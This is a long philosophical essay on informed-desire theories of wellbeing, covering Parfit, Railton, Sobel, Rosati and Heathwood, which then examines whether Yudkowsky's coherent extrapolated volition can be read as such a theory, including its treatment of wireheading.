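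Full information creates a new problem because it would change what a person needs. Griffin supposes that he would want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but his palate is untrained, so giving him caviar now would not benefit him. On LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to go to the cinema. She needs to look up the times, but a fully informed version of her would not want to, since she would already know them.

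In 1986 Railton proposed solving this problem by asking what the informed person would want her actual, uninformed self to want, rather than what she would want for herself. Griffin's informed self can enjoy caviar and still advise the actual Griffin to order something else. Philosophers call this an ideal advisor theory. Yudkowsky idealises people in a similar way when he asks what they would want if they knew more and thought faster.

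But the advisor may not wish her actual self well. Shemmer compares her to a man who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. We can learn the man's own goals from this wish, but not what is good for the neighbour. An advisor might even find her ignorant counterpart pathetic and wish her ill. Stipulating that the advisor is benevolent would make the theory circular, because to be benevolent towards someone is to want what is good for her, and the theory was supposed to explain what that is.

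Some philosophers think idealisation was a mistake from the start. Heathwood argues that eating the pie really is good in itself for the person who wants it, but bad for him overall because it will frustrate many of his other desires, such as not to feel sick and to go on a hike. This explains the case without guessing what he would want if he knew more. It also avoids an objection by David Enoch, which a reader quotes in a comment on *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by the writer Gwern. In Enoch's analogy, we replace a watch's flat battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, it is unclear why they need improving first.

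Crisp's encyclopedia entry adds that if a man would want something under full information but doesn't want it now, giving it to him satisfies no desire he has. Crisp thinks anyone who says it benefits him anyway is an objective-list theorist who uses hypothetical desires to find out what belongs on the list. Many informed-desire theorists would reject that description, since they think things belong on the list only because people would want them if informed. But Crisp is right that they have given up part of what made desire theories attractive, which is the idea that nothing benefits a person unless it appeals to her.

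### Desires about other people's lives

People want many things that have little to do with them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a disease that everyone believes is fatal. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit hearing of it. If every fulfilled desire benefits the person who had it, the recovery made Parfit's life go better. Parfit finds this implausible, and most philosophers agree.

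The scope problem is the difficulty of saying which desires bear on a person's own wellbeing. Parfit's answer is to count only desires about one's own life. In his example, an exile can never again hear from his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, that is not bad for the exile, although he wanted his children to live. But suppose he worked hard to bring them up well, and partly because of his mistakes one becomes unemployable and another a petty thief. His desire to be a successful parent was about his own life, and it has not been fulfilled. Parfit thinks this is bad for him even though he never finds out, and would be just as bad if the children's lives went wrong only after he died, because death would only guarantee that he never knew. Bramble, who denies that Emily Dickinson's posthumous fame did her any good, would disagree.

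Parfit's restriction seems to exclude too much. Many people want their football team to win as intensely as they want anything for themselves, and a win seems good for them even though the desire is about the team. Heathwood therefore suggests that Parfit does not benefit from the stranger's recovery because he never learns of it. If he had read about it in a newspaper, it would be more plausible that he benefited. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, develops a strict version that requires the person to be aware that her desire is satisfied while it is satisfied. The novelist in the experience machine still does not benefit, because she cannot be aware of having written a book that does not exist.

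This answer has its own problem, because it implies that a woman who strongly wants her husband to be faithful, and never discovers that he isn't, suffers no harm. A defender of Forrester could reply that she has at least missed a benefit, since she would have been better off if he had been faithful and she had known it. That reply won't satisfy those who think the affair itself wrongs and harms her. Other philosophers, such as Mark Lukas, keep the simple theory and accept that the stranger's recovery was good for Parfit.

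Generous desires cause a related difficulty. Suppose a woman gives up her career to nurse her brother, knowing exactly what she will lose. She is doing what she most wants with full information, so an informed-desire theory seems to imply that this is best for her and that self-sacrifice is impossible. Heathwood solves this by adding up the fulfilment of all her desires instead of looking only at which outcome she prefers. The outcome she prefers may contain less fulfilment for her than the one she gave up. However, this adding up leads to the strangest results when someone can create new desires.

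### Parfit's addictive drug

Parfit calls a theory "summative" if it gives each fulfilled desire a positive value and each frustrated one a negative value, according to its strength, and adds up these values. He makes an offer to anyone who accepts such a theory. He will inject you with an addictive drug, and from now on you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if you have to wait more than an hour. He will give you ample supplies, so you will never have to wait that long. The injection is not pleasant either, and the rest of your day will go on as before.

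Most people would refuse, and would be sorry if Parfit injected them anyway. But their regret would be mild, since the drug is only a small nuisance, and the desire they fulfil each morning would be very strong. On a summative theory, the fulfilled desires outweigh the regret, so the injection makes them better off.

Parfit considers ignoring any desire that the person would rather not have. This would exclude the addict's desire for the drug, but it would also exclude the desire of someone in agony to be out of that state, since she would rather not have that desire either. We would then have to say that agony is not bad for her. Parfit's own solution is to count only "global" desires, those about one's life as a whole or about some part of it considered as a whole. The addict globally prefers not to be an addict, and that preference already takes into account the desire for the drug that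 she would satisfy each morning.

Parfit thinks that the length of a life raises the same issue. He compares fifty years of great happiness, love and achievement with a life of indefinite length in which each day brings only a few small pleasures. On a summative theory, the drab life is better if it lasts long enough, as the oyster's is for Bentham. Parfit would globally prefer the fifty years. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, replies with a series of lives, each twice as long as the last and about 95% as good year by year. Nearly everyone would prefer the second life to the first, the third to the second, and so on, until the series reaches the drab life. Parfit must find a step where doubling the length does not make up for the 5% loss, or deny that preferring each life to the one before it commits us to preferring the last to the first.

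Another problem is that animals and some mentally disabled people cannot have global desires, and many other people never think about their lives as a whole. It would be odd to conclude that nothing is good for them. It also isn't obvious that a global desire should always take priority over a particular one that conflicts with it. Heathwood imagines a person with a severe religious upbringing who globally disapproves of an innocent pleasure he regularly enjoys. The pleasure still seems good for him.

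Heathwood also doubts that Parfit's case is possible. Parfit holds an attitude account of pleasure, so if the addict badly wants the injection as it goes in, Parfit has to say that she enjoys it and that her habit is no worse than a taste for morning coffee. This objection works against Parfit but not against someone with a felt-quality account. Berridge's evidence of wanting without liking also makes the case seem more plausible than Heathwood suggests. Heathwood could give a better answer by counting only desires for things that truly appeal to a person and excluding mere dispositions to pursue things.

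Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, similarly distinguishes preferring something from having a positive attitude towards it. He would rather not have a headache, but he is indifferent to not having one. If preferring were enough to make something good for him, he could improve his life by acquiring more such preferences and satisfying them. He concludes that something is good for a person only if she has a positive attitude towards it. The addict may have no such attitude towards her injection and may only dread going without it.

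### Adaptive preferences

In Parfit's example, the addict keeps her old wish not to be addicted, so her global desires can still count against the drug. If the drug removed this wish too, none of her desires would count against it. Ordinary life can also remove desires. People who cannot get what they want sometimes come to want only what they can get, and philosophers call the resulting desires adaptive preferences.

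A girl wants to be a doctor but lives in a village with no school. By forty she has stopped thinking about medicine and wants only a dry house and healthy goats, which she has. Her life is going very well by the standard of her present desires, and her global preferences have adapted too. An informed-desire theorist can ask what she would want if she vividly understood what a doctor's life is like. Her old ambition might return. But as Bykvist observes, what someone would want with full information depends on her actual psychological make-up, and if her desires had adapted thoroughly enough, no amount of information would change them.

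Excluding all adapted desires would be a mistake. A dancer who ruins her knees and comes to love teaching has also adjusted her desires to what is possible, and we would usually admire her for it. To count the dancer's new desires but not the villager's, a theorist needs an account of the right way to acquire a desire. The theorist might require desires to be autonomous, which would exclude one produced by subliminal advertising. But this requirement concerns the desire's history, and it does not follow from the idea that getting what we want is good for us. It would also be hard to apply, since nobody chooses the upbringing that gave them their first desires.

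### Earlier and later desires

Heathwood describes a more extreme change, which he calls the Brand-New Life. A billionaire offers to move you to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you have no wish to meet and a career that doesn't interest you. You could never go back to your present home, family or work. He would also give you a "complacency pill", which would gradually make you want all these things and stop missing the old ones. Your present life is decent but has some disappointments. Once the pill had worked, you would get far more of what you wanted than you do now.

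The new life is terrible judged by your current desires, but if you were living it, your desires would make it better for you than the life you would lose. Full information doesn't settle whether the new life is better, because you could know every detail in advance and still refuse, and your later self could know the same details and be glad you accepted.

Most people would want their present desires to decide, but if present desires always decided, a person with no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine could not be better off for trying it, even if she would love it. Letting actual desires decide also makes the verdict depend on the choice. If you refuse the billionaire, your actual desires are the old ones and the new life would have been worse for you, but if you accept, they become the new ones and the new life is better. Parfit gives an everyday example of the same contradiction. He can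 go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he would be glad of whichever he chose. If his actual preference decided, each evening would have been better than the other. Parfit concludes that we should judge each alternative by the preferences he would have in it, and compare their strength. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read the play, the play gives him the better evening.

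Heathwood accepts this, so he also accepts that the Brand-New Life would be better for him. He says he would still turn it down. He doesn't think this irrational, because he doubts that a rational person must always aim at what is best for herself. His position is consistent but uncomfortable for anyone deciding on someone else's behalf. A superintelligence that could rewrite desires could improve almost any life by making the person want whatever was easiest to supply.

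We might try to give past desires some weight. Suppose a man has wanted for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but comes to dread it as the day approaches. His earlier desire seems to count for nothing now. One explanation is that he wanted to skydive only if he would still want to when the day came. Other desires are unconditional. Bykvist, for example, wants to be honest in future even if he stops caring about honesty. We could count only the unconditional past desires, which would give many people an objection to the billionaire. But then a woman who at twenty wanted to remain devout for life, whatever she later came to think, would be worse off for losing her faith at forty, however contented she was without it.

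Bykvist also shows that two natural principles about changing desires contradict each other. One is that a life is good for a person if she would view it favourably while living it. The other is that if she would prefer one life to another whichever of them she led, the preferred life is better for her. Imagine that a woman can become a fiddler or a philosopher, and score her attitudes so that positive numbers mean she is in favour of a life and negative numbers mean she is against it:

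| | Attitude to the fiddler's life | Attitude to the philosopher's life |
|---|---|---|
| If she becomes a fiddler | 0 | −2 |
| If she becomes a philosopher | 8 | 6 |

She would prefer the fiddler's life whichever life she led, so by the second principle it is better for her. But she would be indifferent to her life as a fiddler and would like her life as a philosopher. By the first principle, only the philosopher's life is good for her, so it cannot be the worse of the two. Bykvist keeps the first principle and gives up the second. He thinks a life's value for a person depends on how she feels about it while leading it, not on how she would have felt about it from some other life. His view makes the complacency pill harder to resist, because the pill changes the very feelings he thinks matter.

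### Whether an idealised self could judge, and for whom

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the appeal to fully informed preferences is unworkable because some lives can be assessed only by someone who has experienced them, and experiencing one life can make a person unable to experience another properly. The orphan monk's life illustrates both claims. Part of what it is like to be him is knowing of no other way to live, and an advisor who had already spent thirty years as a cook could not find out what that is like.

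Sobel considers whether the advisor could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but he doubts that this would work. Suddenly remembering a sheltered life, while also remembering a thousand others, may be nothing like having lived it. The process might drive the advisor mad. If she stayed sane, she might see her ordinary self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead. Her opinions would also change over time, so she might contradict her own earlier advice.

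Gwern replies that the argument assumes the advisor must never make a mistake. People compare lives and flavours of ice cream all the time without perfect accuracy. Stephen Campbell proposes that the advisor could compare lives two at a time and produce a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa denies that the advisor needs to live the lives, because enough knowledge about a life would let her assess it from outside.

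These replies are better suited to a method of finding out what is good for someone than to a definition of it. A doctor's estimate can be slightly wrong because there is a separate fact about the patient that it approximates. If a person's good simply is whatever the advisor would want for her, there is no separate fact for the advisor's verdict to approximate. crazy88 and the co-author make this distinction when they discuss CEV. A philosophical theory of value must give a plausible answer in every case, whereas a machine's method for learning what people value need only be accurate enough. A theorist could instead accept that some lives are neither better nor worse than each other, and that full information determines which life is better only in the clearer cases.

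Connie Rosati raised a different worry in 1995, that my idealised self may no longer speak for me. Norlin (1995), a review of her article, explains this with the example of a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her idealised self, who acts as her advisor, must have empathy to understand how much this hurts them. But if the woman has none, she may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want, any more than someone who hates chocolate must order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover would. Rosati also thinks that the advisor would have no stable character. She would have to be so changeable to appreciate fully both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness that she would have no lasting traits on which to base a preference between them.

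Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her objections apply to theories that require full information, not to all informed-desire theories. A theorist could ask what a person would want if she knew everything her own capacities allow her to know. This keeps the advisor recognisable, but the tactless woman would never learn how her friends feel if that requires more empathy than she has. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, suggests counting people's ideals about what sort of person to be among their motivations. This gives the tactless woman a reason of her own to listen to a kinder self, but only if she wishes she were kinder.

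Rosati herself allows that the advisor need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, provided that she addresses the concerns that made us want better information. The case of the woman about to drink bleach poses no difficulty here, since she would be grateful for the advice as soon as she understood it. In Shemmer's harder example, a man's fully informed self converts to a religion, which the facts permit but do not require, and then wants his actual self to convert too. The actual man could know all this and still reasonably decline.

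### The grass-counter

Even if a person's informed desires are stable, her own and free of error, she may want something that seems not worth wanting. John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could make great progress in a useful branch of applied mathematics but prefers to keep counting. On an informed-desire theory, a life of counting grass could be the best life for him.

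Some informed-desire theorists hope that the grass-counter would lose interest in counting grass if he really understood the alternatives. Heathwood sees no reason why he must, and suspects that people who expect full information to change the man's desire are assuming, without noticing, that idealisation removes desires for things that are not worth having. If so, they already believe that some things are good for people independently of desire.

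The more consistent response is to accept that the grass-counter is doing well. We can still think that he is wasting his talent, or that he owes the rest of us some mathematics, without thinking that his life is going badly for him. This response is more plausible if we picture him absorbed and cheerful on the lawn than if we picture him counting grimly because he feels he must. This suggests that our judgement of him depends on whether he enjoys his life as well as whether he gets what he wants.

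Parfit's other, more offensive example is a man who, knowing all the alternatives, would most like to spend his life secretly causing other people as much pain as he can. A desire theorist can condemn him morally but must still say that this life would be best for him. She might answer that no real person, with full information, would want this. Parfit thinks this defence is inadequate, because anyone who admits that the imagined man would be wrong about his own good has already abandoned the theory. The defence also assumes that people's desires will stay roughly as they are, but a superintelligence that could edit desires could create any number of people who most want to count blades of grass.

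Henry Sidgwick, who formulated an early version of the informed-desire theory, rejected it for this sort of reason. He concluded that what is good for a person is what that person would want if their desires were in harmony with reason. This lets us say that the grass-counter is missing something, but only because there is better reason to want mathematics than a count of the lawn. Parfit observes that the things we have good reason to want might be the same things that are on an objective list.

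## Coherent extrapolated volition read as a theory of wellbeing

Yudkowsky gives four reasons why handing Fred box A would not help him when the diamond is in box B, and treats them as ways of stating one problem. The reasons belong to different theories of wellbeing and lead to the same conclusion only because the example is so simple.

### Four reasons for not giving Fred box A

Yudkowsky begins by saying that box A would disappoint Fred and box B would make him happier. A hedonist could give this as the whole reason for preferring B. Yudkowsky then predicts that Fred would later regret choosing A but would be satisfied with choosing B. Here he judges the choice by Fred's later attitude to it, much as Bykvist judges a life by how the person feels about it while leading it. Yudkowsky also says that Fred wanted the box containing the diamond and picked A only because he guessed it was there.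 A simple desire theorist would agree, since Fred already has that desire. Finally, Yudkowsky says that Fred would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was, which is an informed-desire theorist's reason.

Yudkowsky never asks whether a diamond is any good to Fred. An objective-list theorist would want to know that before handing him either box.

Small changes to the story separate the four reasons. Suppose box A holds a glass copy so good that Fred will never discover the difference. He will be just as happy with it and will never regret his choice, but he still won't have the diamond he wanted, and he would still have chosen box B if he had known. Now suppose box A is empty again, and Fred would lose all interest in diamonds if he knew how miners live. He still wants box B now, but he would no longer choose it if he knew more.

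CEV builds on what Fred would have chosen if he had known. Yudkowsky needs this idea when he asks Fred the harder question of what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. Fred is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of AI, so he has no desires about code. He does have some relevant wishes. For instance, he would not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is. To get a fuller answer, we have to ask what he would want after learning a great deal.

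Yudkowsky also wants the machine to avoid whatever people will predictably regret. But a machine could prevent regret by altering Fred until an empty box delighted him, so the absence of regret cannot be the whole test of whether it has helped him.

### What the four clauses add to Brandt and Railton

CEV asks what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. Brandt's and Railton's theories include the first of these changes and most of the second. The last two go further than either of them did.

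If Fred "knew more", he would know where the diamond is. Railton's advisor must be "fully and vividly informed", and Brandt also requires vividness. The 2004 paper does not mention vividness, but it considers a person who resists information. In this case, Fred refuses even to discuss the possibility that the diamond is in box B, yet would be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition on this question "muddled".

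"Thought faster" deals with mistakes about means. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see after another week's thought that three ropes and a teddy bear would do. Railton similarly requires that his advisor make no errors in instrumental reasoning. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase to cover thinking smarter, with extra neurons if necessary. A Fred with several times as many neurons may no longer be recognisably himself, whereas Brandt's smoker still is after he takes in the statistics on lung cancer.

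Fred might still want to murder Steve if he knew more and thought faster. In the longer version of this example, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Correcting his reasoning would remove the excuse but might leave the hatred. However, Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. We can predict that his wish to be free of hatred will strengthen even after he learns that celestial beings are a myth, and that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

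The clause about the people we wish we were therefore gives Fred's wish about his own desires priority over one of those desires. Parfit's appeal to global preferences gives a similar result for the addict. Heathwood's objection to Parfit, that a person's disapproval of her own innocent pleasures should not always override them, also applies to the clause. The clause doesn't help with a man who hates Steve and is glad to be like that. Yudkowsky considers building in a bias towards compassion, but argues that our preference for compassion over hatred is itself a human judgement, which the machine should extrapolate along with the rest.

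Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject aggregated human preferences as a target for AI, but they still defend their own standards of competence and honesty by appealing to what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want.

Brandt and Railton idealise one person at a time. Yudkowsky adds "had grown up farther together" because he does not want to extrapolate the person someone would become alone in a padded cell, and because he hopes that company makes people nicer. He says the process approximates giving someone new knowledge, having her think for a year, and seeing what her opinion would be after fifty years of growing up. Railton's advisor knows more than Fred about Fred's life. The advisor in CEV has also lived another life, and fifty years in company would give Fred new desires as well as correct his mistakes. A different fifty years might give him different desires.

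Yudkowsky's later restatement is closer to Railton's view. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, on Arbital, a reference website he contributed to, asks what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments as quickly as it could, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It no longer includes growing up together as a condition. A companion page, *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, lists Railton's ideal advisor theory among its closest academic antecedents.

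The 2004 formula, "our wish if we knew more", does not specify whether the improved people choose for themselves or for us. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a LessWrong post, argues that someone who already knew a film would not want to watch it. A commenter gives Railton's answer, that the improved selves are advising their past selves, and a person can recommend a film without wanting to see it again. CEV needs this interpretation if it is meant to help the people who exist now.

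### Distance, spread and muddle

One of Yudkowsky's rough measures of how well an extrapolation has gone is "distance", which is mainly how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are today. Fred would readily agree about box B, so the distance is short. His change of heart about Steve is at a medium distance, because he would need long argument and education before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible.

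"Spread" is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that a man will want a banana tomorrow, his volition about the banana is spread. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when he would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. Parfit's choice between the party and *King Lear* is similar, except that he would be glad of whichever he chose.

These measures matter most when a distant self wants something strange. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. He doubts that this justifies filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but thinks it probably justifies stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Distance and spread should weaken a reason to bring something about much faster than a reason to prevent it. He argues that preventing one narrow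 outcome takes less influence over people's lives than steering them into one, and so needs less agreement. Heeding a warning that we will regret something also leaves us free to do almost anything else.

This asymmetry makes sense as caution, but it would be odd in a definition of wellbeing. If what is good for a person simply is what her idealised self would want for her, a life of cheesecake could be the best life for her even if she barely understood it. An informed-desire theorist could reply, with Railton, that nothing is good for her unless she could find it attractive. That would explain why the machine should discount a "yes" from a distant idealised self, but not why it should trust that self's "no" about a harm she finds equally incomprehensible.

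Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human friend should let the matter rest, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in other lives for their own good. He would not apply the same rule to a genie that granted a dangerous wish after Fred told it to stop arguing. The difference is how far we can trust the helper, since Fred's interests are the same in both cases.

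The rules about "yes" and "no" are not a firm part of CEV. Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky decides that they could make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first design, and reclassifies them as possible features of "a Nice Place to Live". He left both passages in the paper to show that he was still working out CEV.

### The case for the informed-desire reading

For a single person, CEV looks like an informed-desire theory. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes that theory in terms of what a fully informed version of you would advise you to want, and Yudkowsky asks almost the same question about Fred in the 2004 paper. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, written at Yudkowsky's institute, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommend "ideal preference theories of value" as a promising basis for machine ethics.

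The examples on Arbital also favour this reading. One concerns someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Yudkowsky accepts settling the matter by measuring which topping they would enjoy most, but not giving vegetarians pepperoni because it would taste best to them. Pleasure can therefore settle a conflict between a person's wishes but not override a clear wish. A hedonist would need some further fact, such as later disgust or guilt, to explain why the pepperoni is unhelpful, whereas for Yudkowsky it is enough that they are vegetarians.

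The strongest textual evidence is a remark Yudkowsky makes about his own values. He says that all he can do is take the answer he would give if he knew more, thought faster, were more the person he wished he were and had grown up farther with everyone else, and "call it the right answer". This treats his improved self as more than a guide to the right answer. He also thinks there is unlikely to be a grand unifying theory for such a self to discover, so people will have to find the answer "by making the decision". An objective-list theorist would instead expect the improved Yudkowsky to recognise what was already good.

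However, he is answering the question "What should I care about?" there, which is much wider than what is good for him. His answer could include justice for strangers or the survival of whales. The Arbital page on extrapolated volition as a normative theory is similarly about what "right" means. It says that when a person asks what is right, the answer depends on extrapolating that person's own mind. So if I ask whether an electrode would be good for Fred, the answer seems to depend on my idealised judgement about Fred. On an informed-desire theory of wellbeing, it would depend on Fred's idealised wishes for himself. These could differ, since I might be a hedonist even after endless reflection and Fred might still want nothing to do with the electrode. In Yudkowsky's examples of helping people, what counts as help depends on the person being helped.

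### The case against

Fred's volition covers everything he would want, including things that have nothing to do with his own life. A wish for a stranger's recovery is part of it whether or not he benefits. This is the scope problem again, and the 2004 paper offers no solution. A machine has good reason to count such wishes when it decides what to do. In Arbital's example, the strong wishes of a small group of animal-rights activists could protect animals that most people don't care about. The protection would presumably be for the animals' sake, and the activists might gain nothing from it.

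CEV also produces one decision for everybody, based on wishes that many extrapolated people share and few strongly oppose. The process considers how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky accepts that the process might overrule him if he turns out to be among the 5% whose considered philosophy is pure libertarianism. On an informed-desire theory, that outcome could be bad for him even if CEV had worked perfectly. He also says that a CEV has "no moral authority" and that he would have no duty to change his opinions to match it.

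The machine is supposed not to intervene where people's wishes do not cohere. If nearly everyone wants to avoid being turned into paperclips but people disagree about the best pizza topping, the machine should prevent the paperclips and leave the choice of topping to them. A theory of wellbeing also has to cover the choice of topping, because some toppings are better for some people. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which treats CEV as a forerunner of its own approach, does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. Even without such an endpoint, there could still be facts about what is good for each person.

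Yudkowsky was less confident that people's extrapolated volitions would agree than critics sometimes suggest. His 2004 paper tells a story about religious terrorists and an atheist who are each building a superintelligence. They agree only that each would advise the other to consult a wiser version of himself and to include the rest of humanity. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such projects would still have anything to fight over, and he allows that humanity may want nothing coherent at all. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) retells the story so that the terrorists and the atheist discover they share a single extrapolated volition.

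His discussion of infants is harder to fit into an informed-desire theory. A machine that extrapolated a six-month-old's wishes in isolation might produce a "super-infant" who never became anything like a human adult, because the wish for babies to grow up is their parents', not their own. Yudkowsky says that this would be following philosophy off a cliff. He would let the extrapolated majority decide, and adds that it may correct him. But if a person's good depended only on her own idealised desires, the parents' wishes could not make growing up good for the baby. Yudkowsky does not say whether he thinks human development is good for her regardless of what she wants, or whether he is making a moral judgement about how to treat infants.

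The most obvious obstacle to reading CEV as a theory of wellbeing is that it is only an initial dynamic. Extrapolated humanity might replace it with code that never consults anyone's volition again, or even become convinced of hedonism and build a hedonistic machine. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* distinguishes between asking improved versions of ourselves which ethical theory to use and treating their wishes as the theory. CEV does the first, so a hedonist or an objective-list theorist could support it if she expected thoughtful people to adopt her view. If she thought that even ideal reflection might miss what is good for people, she would have to oppose CEV, or at least regret the result.

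Philosophers who don't accept desire theories have a further reason to distinguish CEV from wellbeing. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) treats informed preferences and wellbeing as separate goals for an AI, and warns that rational, informed people may still have preferences that harm them. An informed-desire theorist will ask what "harm" means here if the preferences are fully informed and about the person's own life. But Gabriel is right that a designer can choose to satisfy informed preferences without believing that this is the same as promoting wellbeing.

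CEV as a whole is a collective procedure rather than a theory of wellbeing, but it contains an account of what it would mean to help one person. That account is close to informed-desire theory, with extra weight for the person's wishes about what to become.

### Love, laughter and hundreds of drives

The 2004 paper sounds much less like a desire theory when Yudkowsky describes what he values. He names "the light in the heart of humanity" and gives seventeen examples, of which happiness is only one. Others include love, fun, fairness, moral argument, serene wisdom and juvenile mischief. He also describes a story in which robots protect people from all pain and distress but care nothing for their liberty, and he regards that future as lost.

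Yudkowsky's argument against giving a machine a short list of principles relies on the number of things people care about. He represents everything that moves people as a sum of components, U₁(x), U₂(x), U₃(x) and so on. A programmer who roughly copied ten of them would still leave out the eleventh to the two hundred and forty-fifth, and a machine that pursued only the first ten would sacrifice the rest whenever that helped it achieve those ten. The number 245 is only an illustration, and Yudkowsky adds that human psychology does not really run on functions of this kind. Still, the argument assumes that more than pleasure matters, since otherwise a programmer would have only one component to copy.

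This does not make him an objective-list theorist. Drives are whatever moves people, including hatred, so the hundreds of drives are not a list of things that are good for anyone. He mentions the list of treasured things partly to explain why we should care about volition. He argues that any statement about what we should value was produced by a human brain, so extrapolating that brain will take the value into account. On this view, love and mischief are on the list because people would want them there.

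Arbital gives the list a more important role. It begins with the philosopher William Frankena's catalogue, which includes life, consciousness, health and "pleasures and satisfactions of all or certain kinds", among many other items. Extrapolating means starting from these items and whatever else we now value, then considering which arguments would change our minds. We might be wrong about some items, but Yudkowsky thinks we cannot be so wrong that making paperclips is the only good thing. If a procedure gave that answer, he would conclude the procedure was faulty.

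An objective-list theorist could reasonably ask why Yudkowsky is so sure, if the procedure is what makes things good. Yudkowsky would reply that his revulsion at the paperclips is part of the mind that the machine has to extrapolate, so a procedure that ignored it would not be extrapolating him. This keeps informed desire as the basis of value, but only by using our present values to decide which kinds of idealisation count.

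### Whether Sobel's and Rosati's objections apply

Sobel doubts that an idealised self could judge every life a person might lead, and Rosati doubts that such a self would still speak for the person. crazy88 and Luke Muehlhauser examine how far Sobel's objections threaten CEV. They suggest replacing the single advisor, who must live every life and remember them all, with something like the parliament that Bostrom proposed for moral uncertainty. The machine would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and let some of them vote and trade with one another.

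The parliamentary model lets the machine combine advice that changes over time, and no version of the person has to forget one life to experience the next. But no member of the parliament would have lived every life, so its members could still misjudge what they had not experienced. A badly chosen parliament might also consist mostly of versions whom the extrapolation had driven mad. crazy88 and Muehlhauser admit that the model does not clearly answer Sobel's worry that the idealised self would think her ordinary self better off dead.

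In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky answers that worry with a point from behavioural economics. People feel a loss roughly twice as strongly as an equal gain, so an advisor who compared an ordinary life with her own would see an enormous loss. The same habit of judging everything from one's current position also produces circular preferences, which the machine would have to remove anyway. Once it had, the advisor could see an improvement in an ordinary life as the large gain it would be for the person living that life. This removes one reason she might wish her ordinary self dead, though she could have others.

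Yudkowsky also questions Sobel's assumption that living a life puts someone in the best position to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was a wonderful idea, but he does not want the machine to treat that future craving as a reason to give him heroin. He would prefer it to evaluate the experience by his present values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he may acquire later.

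Yudkowsky partly anticipates Rosati's objection in the 2004 paper, where he asks whether today's Fred would recognise any of the educated Freds who might one day write an AI. Her worry grows roughly with the distance between Fred and his advisor. At a short distance Fred would accept the advice as his own, but at a long distance he has no such reason to think the advisor speaks for him. Yudkowsky says he could imagine handing the world to an incomprehensible volition, but only for a comprehensible reason.

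Muehlhauser and crazy88 distinguish between estimating value and defining it. This distinction protects CEV as a procedure for building a machine, but not the theory on Arbital, where Yudkowsky identifies what is right with the result of the extrapolation. If Sobel is correct that some extrapolations have no determinate result, then some questions about value have no answer on that theory.

### Bliss that our extrapolated selves would reject

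On the informed-desire reading, an electrode wireheads a person if it gives her bliss that her extrapolated self would reject for her. If her extrapolated self would welcome the bliss, the electrode leaves out nothing that makes her life good. Whether bliss counts as wireheading can therefore differ from person to person, whatever humanity decides collectively. If most of extrapolated humanity chose bliss and the machine gave it to everyone, it would still wirehead the people whose extrapolated selves objected.

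Yudkowsky expects people to object. Arbital gives one reason not to defer to whatever people happen to believe in a thousand years: they might have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while modifying their own brains. But he cannot guarantee that extrapolated people would object, and the "knew more" condition may make them less likely to. In 2010 Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, suggested that an AI might find that we would prefer the electrode if we knew what it felt like. He compared this to choosing red ice cream because you like the colour, when you would choose the blue if you knew how both tasted.

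In *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* (2010), Kaj Sotala replied that he would switch to the blue ice cream because he already wanted whichever tasted best. Someone who wants the best life she can have, as long as the enjoyment doesn't come from an electrode, has no such reason to switch. Sotala also doubted that giving her a memory of bliss would change what she wanted, since remembering happiness does not bring it back. Brandt would probably find such a memory too faint to count as vivid information. If so, we have to find a way to make her understand what the bliss is like without making her crave it, and neither Dai nor Sotala can say in advance what she would then choose.

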